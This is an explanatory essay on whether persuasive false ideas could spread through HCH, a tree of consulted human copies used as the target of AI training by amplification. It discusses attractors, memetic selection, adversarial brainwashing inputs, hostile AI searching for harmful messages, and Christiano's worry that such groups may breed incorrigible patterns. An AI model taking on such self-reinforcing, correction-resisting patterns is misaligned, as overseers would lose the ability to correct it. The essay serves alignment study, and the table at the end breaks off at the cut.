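# Can persuasive false ideas spread through a tree of consulted human copies?

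## What is a tree of consulted human copies, and what passes through it?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering hard questions. A person who gets a question can ask copies of themselves about parts of it, and those copies can consult further copies, forming a tree. Could a persuasive idea that is false, or that distorts its readers' values, start in one branch and spread to the rest through the answers, as crazes and ideologies spread among people?

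The definition comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, a repost on the forum LessWrong of a text from January 2016) describes a human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine to consult. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another.

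Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude about a question after thinking it through properly. In an earlier post, which Adam Shimi quotes in *Epistemology of HCH*, he called this the person's "considered judgment", meaning the answer they would reach after a few days with all their normal tools, plus an oracle that immediately returns their considered judgment on any other question. Shimi points out that nobody can check this definition against observation, because nobody has access to such judgments. HCH is a proposal about what "considered judgment" should mean, and unlike most such proposals, it has enough structure for engineers to aim at. It is the target of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a scheme for training AI models.

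Christiano granted that HCH had plenty of problems, and he saw a tension between two things he wanted from it. A cautious person makes the system weaker but more likely to stay true to what that person cares about. The same tension applies to persuasive ideas, because a copy who refuses to take in any unfamiliar argument is hard to mislead but also hard to teach.

If Hugh only forwarded his question to the machine, every copy would do the same, and the recursion would never end because no one would do any work. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a policy that avoids this. Hugh answers any question he can, and when a question is too complicated, he splits it and consults the machine separately on each piece.

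If the questions might never run out, the definition also allows more than one answer. Another commenter, cousin_it, noticed that HCH could then return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into returning the same answer, and this would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition then has a whole class of solutions, and said that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out. A finite tree doesn't have this particular problem, because the copies at the bottom answer without help and each copy above them works from the answers below it. Some copy has to write a harmful message before it can spread, so the message can't appear merely because it is consistent with itself.

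### A tree of thirteen copies

Take a city that must choose between a tram line and a network of express buses. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, split a comparison of two transit designs into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then split some of those again. Trimmed a little, their breakdown makes a small tree. (The tram, the buses, the three detailed questions about risk and all the answers are fictional.)

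| Sub-question from the top copy | Further questions that the receiving copy asks | Answer sent back up |
|---|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Which riders does each serve well or badly? How many people can each carry, and how many will ride? How fast and reliable is each? | The buses, slightly, because they reach the outer districts. |
| Which design costs less? | What will construction cost? What will maintenance cost? What will each do to the streets and the landscape? | The buses for the first twenty years, the tram after that. |
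| What could go wrong? | What could delay construction? What if the ridership forecast is wrong? What if the money runs out halfway? | The city can scale back the buses, but it cannot use half a tram line. |

The copy who is given the city's original question is the root. The root asks three sub-questions, each of which goes to a fresh copy, and each of those copies asks three more. The last nine copies consult nobody and are called leaves. The branching factor *b* is the number of questions asked by each copy above the leaves, here 3. The depth *d* is the number of steps from the root to a leaf, here 2. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 copies. For other values the count is 1 + *b* + … + *b*^*d*, or (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

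Answers then travel back up the cost branch. The leaf with the construction question sends the cost copy an estimate for each design, perhaps with half a page of reasoning. Two more leaves do the same for maintenance and for the streets. The cost copy reads and weighs all this, then writes the single sentence in the table. The root reads three such sentences and decides for the buses, without ever seeing what the leaves wrote.

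Combining the answers takes value judgments, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to decide how much money a quieter street is worth, or how large a risk of delay the city should accept. The cost copy has already made some of these judgments by the time the root reads that the buses are cheaper. An idea that shifts those judgments can therefore change the final answer even if every figure in the tree is correct.

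Proponents have much larger trees in mind. Under Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each person had one day to think and could make ten queries to the next level, with ten levels in total. That tree has 1,111,111,111 copies, nine in ten of them leaves, and their days add up to about three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass each other references to material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reply was that one day is not enough even to get fluent with calculus.

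### The channels between copies

Each copy starts as the same person, with no memory of what the others have done. Copies can affect one another only through messages.

The questions passed down the tree carry background, assumptions and a choice of words as well as a request. "Which design costs less?" and "How badly will the tram overrun its budget?" are about the same facts, but the second assumes the tram will go over budget. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could also pass down the whole chain of questions that led to the current one, so that copies notice when they are going in circles. This would be useful, and it would also show each leaf the wording of every copy above it on the same path.

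Answers go up the tree and can contain a conclusion, the reasons for it, advice to the reader, or an admission that the copy made no progress. Limits on message length would restrict what can pass in both directions, but would also reduce what the tree can work out.

Sibling copies do not talk to each other, so the copy with the cost question and the copy with the risk question are connected only through their parent. Vaniver remarked that, for this reason, a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. A false idea can also arise independently in different branches, so finding it in two of them does not prove that it spread from one to the other.

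Siblings can't communicate directly, but an idea can pass from one to another through their parent if the parent asks its questions one at a time. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues set out, the person reads the answer to each sub-question before choosing the next, so an early answer can shape a later question. Suppose that the leaf with the construction question adds a remark that the city's transport office always lies about trams. If every copy sends out all three questions at once, the remark can reach only the cost copy and the root. Now suppose that copies ask one question at a time, and that the root starts with cost and the cost copy starts with construction. The cost copy can include the remark in its questions about maintenance and streets, and then in its answer to the root. The root can include it in its questions about usefulness and risk, and the copies who receive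 those can pass it to their six leaves, so that all thirteen copies have met it. If the last leaf of the last branch had made the remark instead, only its parent and the root could have read it, whichever way the copies ask.

These counts measure how far an idea can spread but not how likely it is to spread that far, since a copy has to choose to repeat it at each step. Much depends on how careful each reader is. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can divide up reasoning tasks, notes in its survey *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that a plain mistake by a copy in the middle can spoil the overall answer if the copies who use it are not careful enough. Ought also describes a subtler failure, in which every copy does their best with the context they have and nothing they do looks like a mistake up close. The computation still goes wrong because no one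 can see the whole of it.

### What strong HCH adds

In the basic version, now also called weak HCH, a copy answers once and is gone. Christiano later proposed an extension, strong HCH, in which copies remain available for further conversation. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, but Christiano came to mean the strong one.

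In Ought's account of strong HCH, creating a copy is separate from sending that copy a message. The person who creates a copy gets a reference to them, a kind of address. A message to that address brings back a reply and a new address for the copy as they are after the exchange. The old address still reaches the copy as they were before it, so the root could argue with the cost copy for an hour, then return to the copy from before the argument and ask again. Messages can also contain addresses, so one copy can put another in touch with a third.

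Each of these features changes how an idea can spread. With follow-up messages, an argument no longer has to succeed in one reading, because its author can answer objections as they come up. A suspicious reader can also press for evidence, which the basic version allows only by starting over with a new copy. Addresses remove the need for relays. In the basic tree, the remark about the transport office reaches the root only if the cost copy chooses to repeat it. In strong HCH, the cost copy can give the root the leaf's address. The root can then hear the remark from the leaf with all its persuasive detail, and send the risk copy to the same leaf.

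References to documents and data work in a similar way. A copy can pass on a reference without opening it, which Ought values because it lets people who can each read only a few pages handle a whole book between them. A copy who doesn't open the reference isn't exposed to the idea inside but also doesn't filter it, so the next reader gets the material exactly as its author wrote it.

Zhu's description goes further than Ought's. Zhu's copies communicate with each other directly and read from and write to a shared external memory. Zhu includes the memory for tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as building a rocket when the person inside the tree has never learned calculus, but says the details remain confusing. A shared memory greatly changes how ideas can spread, because a single entry could reach every copy who looks there, in any branch, without passing through a chain of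 people. Ought's version of strong HCH has no shared memory. Ought prefers designs in which a copy affects the rest of the tree only through whoever asked the question, because the copy's job is then easier to define as returning whatever is most helpful to that person. The two systems therefore differ considerably in their exposure to persuasive false ideas, although both are called strong HCH.

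### From copies to trained models

No HCH exists, and no one can build one as defined, because it requires unlimited perfect imitations of a person, each of which must wait while the copies below it work out an answer. Trials with real people can only approximate this. Ought prefers to have a different worker take over after each sub-question and read the previous worker's notes, which gives up the assumption that everyone in the tree is the same person.

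IDA replaces the imitated person with a trained model. A human receives a question, puts sub-questions to the current model one at a time, and writes an answer from the replies. The model then trains to predict these answers, so that it learns to do alone what it and the human did together. At first its replies are random, and the human has to answer without its help. Once it has learned to answer easy questions, the human can use its replies to answer somewhat harder ones. The model then learns those, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

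In IDA, only one level of the tree is ever carried out explicitly, between the human and the current model. The finished model will generally not reason by the steps the human used, and according to Zhu, no model in the process thinks the way an HCH would. Ideas also spread differently. In HCH, a strange remark by one leaf occurs once, and it spreads only if other copies pass it along. In IDA, the joint answers of the human and the model are training data. If the remark appears in enough of them, the next model may learn to make it unprompted, and then every copy of that model will have the same tendency.

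The experiments in the 2018 paper do not test for this. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The program had no opinions to change, and the messages contained no arguments. The method worked, and was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers.

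People who worked on the scheme took the possibility seriously. Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano read and broadly endorsed, lists ways that a group of well-meaning agents could fail. One is that an input such as "some weirdly compelling argument" makes them behave unpredictably or work against their operator's wishes. The FAQ leaves open how to keep such a group well-meaning as its abilities grow.

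## How could a false idea take hold among well-meaning copies?

A false idea can start when a leaf misreads a source, or finds an unsound argument convincing, and reports it in good faith. Usually this spoils only one answer, because the copy above has other answers to weigh and a different question to settle. To spread like a craze, the idea needs some process that carries it further than ordinary mistakes go. Forum writers have proposed two such processes, convergence and selection.

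Convergence happens when copies change messages in similar ways as they retell them. Suppose a leaf reports that a tram line abroad cost 12 per cent more than planned, mostly because the builders hit an old sewer. Its parent shortens this to "trams tend to run over budget", and the next copy up writes "trams always run over budget". In another branch, a leaf reports a late delivery of rails, and after two retellings this has become the same sentence. Each retelling moved towards a general rule because a rule is easier to state and remember than the details of one project, so the false claim could take hold without any message having to outcompete another.

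Selection happens when copies repeat some messages more often than others, even if they repeat each one word for word. If thirty leaves each add a remark and their parents pass on only the striking ones, unchanged, the root reads only striking remarks.

Scholars of culture have long argued over the same distinction. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs are "memes", which spread from mind to mind by copying, and that the ones people copy most become common. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people usually rebuild ideas from what they heard rather than copy them. He argued that the rebuilt versions drift towards forms that human minds find natural, which he called cultural attractors.

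Both processes can happen at once, but they require different conditions. Convergence requires a long chain of retellings and would happen even with only one message. Selection requires many messages and too little room to pass them all on. A rule that copies must quote each other exactly would keep a message about the sewer from changing into one about a tram law, but it wouldn't affect which messages the copies choose to quote.

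### Attractors in a chain of copies

Charlie Steiner discussed convergence in *HCH Speculation Post #2A* (2021), a LessWrong post. He asked whether an ideal HCH would give good answers if its only safeguard were spoken advice to the person inside on how to divide up questions. Each copy in his setup has about two weeks of subjective time to work on an answer.

Steiner borrows the word "attractor" from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. He uses it for a set containing a small share of all possible messages, where a copy who receives any message in the set sends out another message in the set. One of his examples is "very sad text". If reading something very sad reliably makes the person write something very sad, the sadness persists down the chain even though the words differ every time. The empty message is also an attractor if the person does nothing unprompted. Attractors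 can also be good, since well-thought-out answers might support more well-thought-out answers.

This definition exactly fits only one part of HCH, the chain formed by the root's first question, the first question that its recipient asks, and so on. Each copy in the chain asks their first question before receiving any replies, so they have only the question they were given, and the same person does the same thing to each new input. In a finite tree, every such chain must end with a copy who asks nothing. Some attractors would prevent that. Steiner imagines a person who consults a copy about anti-malarial drugs when asked about malaria vaccines, and consults a copy about vaccines when asked about the drugs, so the chain never ends. The sad text doesn't prevent a chain from ending, since a copy who receives a sad text can still ask nothing.

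Answers going up the tree are harder to treat this way, and they matter more because the tree's output depends on them. A copy's answer depends on the question and all the other replies they received, as well as the one that might carry a false idea. Steiner thinks there is almost certainly no small set of replies where reading one would lead a copy to answer with one from the same set, whatever the question. He therefore loosens the definition to a "probable attractor", a set that maps to itself with high probability, given some distribution over everything else that influences the copy.

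A probable attractor has a lifetime. If an answer stays within the set with probability 0.9 at each level, it lasts ten levels on average, and its chance of getting through ten levels in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Steiner notes that the lifetime can be infinite if the probabilities approach 1 quickly enough. For example, if the probabilities of staying are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the answer has an even chance of never dropping out. If they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, they approach 1 too slowly, and the answer is certain to drop out eventually. An idea could have an infinite lifetime only if each retelling made the next copy more likely to pass it on, perhaps because every copy added another reason to believe it.

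Whether this affects the final answer depends on how deep the tree is compared with how fast messages converge, and on how large the attractors are. Steiner says that describing the tree in terms of attractors is pointless if there are "10 jillion" tiny ones.

### Four kinds of attractor

Attractors differ from mere repetition because they repair themselves. If a copy receives a message that departs a little from the pattern, the copy's own habits of thought push the next message back towards it. Steiner used this to guess what the attractors in HCH would be, and described four kinds. (The tram examples here are not his.)

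He starts with *framings* of the problem. Someone prompted to think about a question in one way may keep thinking about it that way, although a different prompt would have led them just as easily in another direction. Suppose the root asks how badly the tram will overrun its budget. The cost copy then asks which parts of the work are most likely to overrun. A leaf finds that tunnelling usually stays within budget but reports that its overruns are "smaller than feared", so the good news is passed back up the tree as a kind of bad news.

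Other attractors persuade by ordinary reasoning. Steiner's examples are a persuasive case for working on a different task and an apparent answer to the whole problem, which a copy would naturally want to report. A leaf might conclude that the city should charge drivers for using the roads and would then need neither the tram nor the buses. If a copy's summary leaves out a step of the argument, the next copy can probably reconstruct it because both reason the same way. The argument therefore survives careless retelling far better than a table of construction costs would.

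*Emotional style* can spread separately from content. A leaf who has just read about a fatal tram accident writes an alarmed paragraph, and a parent who reads it writes in alarm too. Even if every statement in the chain is correct, the tone can change how much weight a copy gives to risk compared with cost, which is one of the value judgments that copies make on the root's behalf. Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on how easily people influence each other in a game of "emotional telephone".

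His last kind of message *hijacks the channel*. A reader passes it on despite a sensible earlier resolution, usually by way of a slippery slope. His examples are a joke so funny that you want to share it and a seductive conspiracy theory. The copies might resolve to report only what they were asked about, but then a leaf notices that the transport office changed its forecast just before an election and decides this is worth half a sentence in its report. The parent reads it and asks the next leaf to look into the election.

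Steiner thought only this last kind was likely to be bad in itself, since a framing can be helpful and a convincing argument can be right. He worried that messages in a long-lived attractor persist because of features of human psychology, including its weak points, which doesn't make them well reasoned. He compared this to extremal Goodhart, in which a measure that tracks quality well in ordinary cases stops tracking it at the extremes. A colleague's decision to pass on a message is usually a sign that it is useful, but that sign may mean least for messages passed on through ten levels. Steiner also saw no reason to expect a single "good reasoning" attractor to contain all the good behaviour for every question.

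### Why a brainwashing message would not get far

A separate worry, easily confused with this one, is that some inputs could make a copy abandon the goals it shares with the rest of the tree. David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, considered such inputs in *HCH and Adversarial Questions* (2022). They included ordinary ideological arguments and threats, such as a seemingly valid proof that many simulated versions of the reader will be tortured unless the reader obeys. Udell also thought there might be short strings that look like nonsense but change a person's goals, much as flashing lights can trigger a seizure. Human brains didn't evolve to be secure, and people have read only a tiny fraction of all possible text.

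Such strings may well exist, but they are unlikely to spread widely. Finding one would take luck or an enormous search. It would also work only as written, so if a copy paraphrased it or dropped a line, the next reader would see gibberish. Steiner had made the same point in his own post, calling a highly optimised light pattern that brainwashes viewers into passing it on "a terrible attractor", because nothing in the viewer restores it after a small error. He argued that the large attractors will look like ordinary human nature taken to an unusual degree.

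Commenting on Udell's paper, Steiner argued that inputs built to break one person are almost impossible to eliminate, but matter little for safety unless a powerful adversary is searching for them. Attractors, in Steiner's view, can arise without an adversary because people naturally search for self-reinforcing patterns, but changing the system's settings can eliminate them more easily. Udell agreed, writing that he had been thinking of lights that trigger seizures and their textual equivalents, and had changed his view significantly.

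Adversaries may still exist. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of HCH, asked Udell about hostile AI systems outside the tree, which could search for a message that looks harmless but leads a copy inside to produce a dangerous question. Udell answered that he had not pictured AI-assisted adversaries with access to HCH. A copy could also start such a search by accident, for instance by running a powerful theorem prover.

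Udell had argued that it's much harder to convert someone to a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. Another commenter replied that the first 280 characters only have to get the parent to ask questions that continue the conversion. In a tree, then, limiting the length of each message doesn't limit the length of the argument, because a copy who keeps asking follow-up questions can receive a book-length argument in short replies, having chosen each question itself.

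### How much does convergence explain?

Steiner called his guesses about attractors pure speculation, and he was unsure even whether probable attractors are common. They seem obviously common when a function that has attractors is subject to small random disturbances, because most of those disturbances change little. But if someone can move a simple machine to the worst possible nearby state at each step, probable attractors seem obviously rare, because one well-chosen change is enough to move the machine out. Copies in a tree face disturbances that are neither fully random nor hostile, so neither case shows whether probable attractors are common among them.

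One commenter objected more generally that if imitations of researchers would end up in a strange attractor, the researchers themselves are presumably heading for it too, so HCH makes their position no worse. Steiner accepted that a human life can be seen as a process with probable attractors, but he saw three differences. A tree is a psychological "monoculture" made up of one person, which should make its attractors larger, longer-lived and weirder. The messages between copies are tiny compared with what a person carries over from one day to the next. And each message is supposed to be an answer, while the brain state a person carries into the next day doesn't have to be.

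The commenter disputed the last of these, since the copies themselves decide what counts as an answer. The root could ask for the most useful thoughts it can come up with in a million iterations. Each copy would ask the next for the result of one fewer iteration, then study the reply and improve on it. This removes the pressure to produce a neat answer, but it also turns the tree into a single chain a million steps long, so even a slight pull at each step could build up. That helps only if the chain ends up at the good kind of attractor, and neither of them had a way to tell whether it would.

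Steiner thought the practical consequences would be worst for questions that require philosophical progress. If the person is in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy starts in the same frame and interprets both the question and the replies in line with it. The person could know this and instruct the copies to look for any argument that might transform their outlook, but then the replies most likely to reach the root would be attractors. Steiner thought this limits how deep and adventurous such a search can safely be, and leaves HCH "highly subject to philosophical luck".

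Training a model to approximate HCH adds further ways to converge. A model that predicts people well will probably learn where their exchanges tend to end up, and could then produce that end point directly, without the steps in between. Steiner saw a second risk if many instances of the model influence each other during training. People are easier to predict in some states than in others, so rewarding a model for accurate predictions could favour outputs that put people into the predictable states. He thought that inspecting the model might reveal open optimisation for spreading, but would be less likely to reveal attractors that the model had picked up by imitating human reasoning.

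### Wentworth's argument from selection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the case for selection in a comment under his own post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). As the title suggests, the post was meant to convey his intuitions, and he warned readers that his considered views were usually kinder. It described HCH as an "infinite bureaucracy" that would fail as bureaucracies do, whatever the intentions of the people in it. When Dai asked for an example, Wentworth gave one with roughly these premises:

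1. Now and then a copy far down the tree will put its own question aside and answer that "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", with an argument attached.
2. These messages differ in memetic fitness, that is, in how likely a reader is to pass them on, and a message can be fit whether or not X is true.
3. On their way up the messages meet, and the copies who receive them have to choose which to pass further.
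4. The tree is exponentially large, so if even a modest fraction of copies send such messages, there will be a great many of them.

If all this holds, the messages that reach the root could be extremely good at getting passed on, because they have outcompeted a huge number of others. Wentworth stressed that this would apply even if every copy meant well and did their best. He had in mind what another forum post called "unconscious economics". For example, a town's bakeries may all charge sensible prices even though no baker has studied pricing, because those that charged too much or too little have closed.

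In a larger version of the fictional transport tree, with four levels below the root, one leaf is asked the price of steel rails. While looking for it, the leaf finds an article saying the city's transport office once hid a cost overrun. The leaf reports the price and adds that the root urgently needs to know the office's figures may be forged.

The copy one level up, who had asked about the cost of materials, cannot check the claim that the figures are forged. The materials copy passes it on because that takes only one sentence, and leaving it out could ruin the whole decision if the claim is true. The construction copy, one level higher, receives this warning and also hears from the copy who studied the ground that old mine workings might run under a short stretch of the tram route, although the maps disagree. The construction copy has room for one remark and leaves out the mine workings,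 because they would affect only that stretch, while forged figures would affect everything. The cost copy then hears about the figures from the construction copy and about a gap in the bus maker's warranty from the maintenance copy. The cost copy makes the same choice for the same reason, so the root reads that the figures are forged.

Each copy tried to help the root, and each choice is easy to defend. But in this story the mine was real, and the message about it lost because its author was careful about what the maps showed. Convergence also changed the message about the office, which lost its "may be" as it was passed along. Dropping a qualification makes a warning shorter and more alarming, so the next copy is more likely to choose it.

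### Testing the premises

A commenter on Udell's paper argued that good intentions make a copy more likely to put its question aside. Suppose a person is asked for the capital of France but knows that writing "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. Someone who cares about the world writes "42". A copy who cared only about answering the question would write "Paris", and would also never send an unrequested warning about forged figures. Shared values therefore support Wentworth's first premise, provided that copies sometimes wrongly believe they know something very important.

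False messages can spread, but truth can still affect a message's fitness, because copies check what they read when they can. Another commenter on Wentworth's post suspected that HCH is especially vulnerable because its copies have so few chances to test ideas against the world, and asked about a tree of people who each work in a laboratory. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the copies could run experiments. He didn't think the lack of experiments was fatal, because background knowledge already contains far more evidence than any experiment ever run. But copies without a laboratory would have to devote much of their work to keeping their ideas grounded in evidence.

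The premise about competition looks weakest, because the copies answer different questions and most of their messages aren't rivals. A parent who asks for the price of rails and the price of land needs both answers, however gripping one of them is. Only the extra material competes, such as warnings, advice and proposals to do something else. Even then, the mine and the forged figures competed only because the copies that wrote them had a common ancestor below the root. Much of the supposed search through an exponentially large space therefore consists of separate small contests. A message also passes through at most *d* rounds of choice on its way to the root, while a rumour in a town has no such limit. The number of messages that survive those rounds depends on the pass-on probability.

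A copy can also ignore an irrelevant answer. If a parent asks for the price of rails and gets a manifesto, the parent can discard it and ask a fresh copy, but will already have read the manifesto. Discarding answers works well against obvious digressions. It works less well against a message addressed to the root, because the parent may not know what the root was asked and so can't tell whether the message is relevant. Passing the whole chain of questions down the tree, as Vaniver suggested for other reasons, would help with this.

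So the argument applies mainly to general-purpose messages, which seem relevant to any question. They compete at every meeting point, and no copy can easily dismiss them as off-topic. They are a much smaller class than all answers, but they include most of what people would call an ideology.

### Do shared values remove the problem?

Dai objected to the comparison with human organisations. He had studied the economic theory of why firms exist and why markets fail, and pointed out that it relies throughout on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same things, most of the inefficiencies in these models would vanish, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist. In a real office, people take credit for others' work because they benefit from it. Copies of one person who all care about the root's question have no such motive. Wentworth's experience of offices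 might therefore be weak evidence about HCH, and Dai asked why Wentworth did not present a theory that predicted trouble there, if one existed.

Wentworth answered that selection for persuasive false ideas doesn't require bad incentives. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where everyone basically wanted the same thing and hardly anyone tried to game the credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Copies in HCH would still tend, by reflex, to leave out evidence against their own answers. A claim is more convincing without the counter-evidence, so selection would carry it further up the tree. If the copies could run tests, they would also tend to avoid those that might prove them wrong. When a prediction failed, the claims of copies who managed to shift the blame to another branch would survive.

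Wentworth seems to be right on the narrow point. None of his four premises is about what the copies want for themselves, so giving them all the same values doesn't make any premise false. Dai's objection still weakens the general forecast that HCH will fail as bureaucracies do, because shared values remove one large cause of bureaucratic failure and it is unclear how much failure the remaining causes would produce. Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH for this and other reasons, kept asking why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

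Another commenter proposed using the tree's free labour for checking, with 90 or even 99 per cent of its work going to surveillance, incentives and training in careful reasoning, a share no human project could spare. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do all this work itself, and that the work looked about as hard as the alignment problem HCH was supposed to solve. The checkers are also copies of the same person, so a hundred of them can catch a slip that one copy made by chance, but they will all be misled by an argument that reliably misleads that person.

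Wentworth did not think that memetic selection in particular would cripple a tree made of his own copies, because they would be on the lookout for it, though he wasn't confident. He imagined that they would mostly refuse to take part, and guessed that the output would be something like "lol nope". He was much more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. He was also suspicious of his own prediction, because most people probably believe that a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

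Whoever builds an HCH chooses the person, so it may not matter that most people would do badly. But someone would have to identify a person who would do well, and Wentworth's self-doubt suggests that asking the candidates would not help. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful about trees of his own copies, agreed that unconscious economics could be a major problem for dividing up tasks. However, he did not see strong real-world evidence that this problem alone is enough to make teams of agents not worthwhile.

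### Christiano's earlier remark

Christiano raised this possibility before either post, in an essay on how copies of himself might form a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. He wanted the group to stay "corrigible", meaning cooperative with its user in being honest, forthcoming, and willing to help notice and correct mistakes. He wrote that the group may not be corrigible even if every member is. The group applies selection pressure to the patterns and behaviours that spread through it, and some of these patterns "may themselves become powerful incorrigible consequentialists".

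Christiano's idea goes further than Wentworth's argument. A warning about forged figures spreads only because readers find it important, whereas Christiano was imagining patterns that act as if they were pursuing a goal and that resist correction. For example, a message might also include advice on how to phrase the next answer, which doubts to settle in advance and which copies to leave uninformed. If messages with better advice get further, the ones near the root will contain good advice, even though nobody planned this.

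Christiano nevertheless thought the problem was probably solvable by reliability amplification and security amplification. Reliability amplification deals with failures that strike at random. If one copy in a million fails this way, a group can require several copies to agree, since it will rarely contain two that are failing at once. Security amplification deals with arguments that would mislead every copy. The group splits each message into pieces simpler than the simplest message that could mislead a single person, so that nobody reads anything dangerous. He was hopeful because both methods work on groups as well as on individuals. If a group sometimes comes under the influence of a harmful pattern, one can treat that group as a single unreliable member and build a safer group out of many such groups.

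Cutting text into pieces works better against complicated harmful patterns than simple ones. An elaborate campaign of persuasion would probably fail if it were cut up. But the attractors Steiner described are mostly simple, and they would get through because a framing or an alarmed tone fits into half a dozen words. These simple patterns are more likely to make a copy's answers somewhat worse than to turn it against its user.

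The size of the tree also matters. Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 100 million questions drawn at random would contain none that could mislead a careful person, felt unsafe at 10^30, and didn't know where in between the trouble would begin. The tree with ten queries per copy and ten levels asks more than a billion questions to answer one, which is in the uncertain range. Its questions also aren't drawn at random, since each comes from a copy who has just been reading what other copies wrote. Christiano found the matter "pretty complicated and confusing". He said that the biggest thing missing was tools for analysing such groups, and that people might notice more problems once those tools existed.

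## Why do copies of one person share the same weaknesses?

Reliability amplification works only if the copies fail at different times. Christiano's example of such a failure was a rare urge to watch the world burn, which would strike one copy while the others stayed sensible. But if a clever argument would convince Christiano to sabotage his own work, it would convince all ten copies of him if they were shown it.

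The urge is a chance failure, while the argument exposes a systematic one. A kitchen scale can have both kinds of error. Averaging ten weighings of the same flour evens out the trembling of the needle, but if the scale reads 20 grams too high every time, the average will also be 20 grams too high.

Copies have the same memories, education, values and habits of thought, so what makes one easy to mislead makes the others easy to mislead too. Suppose the person in the transport tree once lost a family shop to a road scheme and has distrusted planners ever since. Every copy who read that the transport office always lies about trams would then be inclined to believe it. A committee of thirteen residents might include a retired engineer who knows how the office makes its forecasts and could question the remark. If the simulation contains no randomness, ten copies who read exactly the same words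 will all give the same answer.

### Five strangers and five copies

Shared weaknesses can make a misleading idea far more likely to get through a chain of people. Suppose the idea persuades 10 per cent of people and has no effect on the rest, and that it has to pass through five people in a row. If they are five different people picked at random, the probability that all of them pass it on is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If they are all copies of one person picked at random, the probability is 1 in 10, because the idea gets through whenever that person is susceptible.

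Copying has not made anyone more gullible. If the five read the idea separately, it convinces an average of 0.5 of them, whether they are strangers or copies. It has a 41 per cent chance of convincing at least one of five strangers. Because copies share the same resistance as well as the same weaknesses, it has a 10 per cent chance of convincing all five copies and a 90 per cent chance of convincing none.

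The same holds when people are only partly susceptible. Let τ be the probability that a given person passes the idea on. A chain of *k* strangers passes it on with probability (average τ)^*k*. For a chain of *k* copies of one person, the probability is the average of τ^*k*, which is never smaller. If the susceptible tenth pass the idea on only 80 per cent of the time, five copies pass it on with a probability of about 3 per cent, and five strangers with a probability of about 1 in 300,000. The copies are still about ten thousand times as likely to pass it on.

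A large tree will also produce many ideas. Suppose that 1,000 different misleading ideas each start at the bottom of a five-person chain, and that each appeals to its own random tenth of the population. On average, 100 of them would get through five copies of one person. If the chain were made up of strangers, there would be about a 1 in 100 chance that even one got through. Real weaknesses are less evenly spread across people, so a careful person might let through five ideas and a careless one 500. Any single idea gets past either all the copies or none, but with so many ideas, at least one is almost certain to spread unless the person is very hard to mislead.

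Because all copies have the same weaknesses, testers need to search for them in only one mind. Christiano estimated that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, could try about two million questions in a year. He suspected that a little deliberate effort would turn up misleading questions 10 to 1,000 times as often as drawing questions at random.

### Where a chain of like-minded learners ends up

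Shared dispositions also affect how an idea changes as copies retell it. Steiner guessed that messages drift towards forms that suit the person's psychology. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved something similar for idealised learners. Their paper, *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, examines how languages change through iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the one before.

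In their model, a learner receives some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new data for the next learner. All learners follow Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here P(*h*) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to a hypothesis *h* before seeing the data *d*. The rule combines the prior with P(*d* | *h*), which measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, to give the posterior, P(*h* | *d*). Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need to adopt a hypothesis, so it covers anything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to accept, including past experience and limits of memory. All learners in the model have the same prior, as copies of one person would.

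Suppose each learner samples a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability. As the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. The original data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. The distribution of hypotheses stops changing once it matches the prior. Hypotheses then occur as often as learners expect, so the data do too, and averaging the posterior over those data gives the prior again: Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*).

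Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages, and the same numbers can be applied to the tram example. Suppose that each copy in a chain holds one of two views, that tram projects usually overrun their budgets or that they usually keep to them. Before reading anything, the person thinks the first view is 60 per cent likely to be right. Each copy reads one remark, adopts a view and writes one remark for the next copy. Half of all remarks concern matters on which the two views agree, so they give no evidence for either. The others fit the writer's view 95 per cent of the time. An uninformative remark leaves the reader's probability for overruns at 60 per cent, while an informative one raises it to 97 per cent or lowers it to 7 per cent, depending on which view the remark fits.

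Now the chain starts with a copy who believes trams keep to their budgets. The table gives the chance that a later copy believes they go over budget, both for copies who sample a view and for copies who always pick the more likely one.

| Steps after the first copy | Copies sample | Copies pick the likelier view |
|---|---|---|
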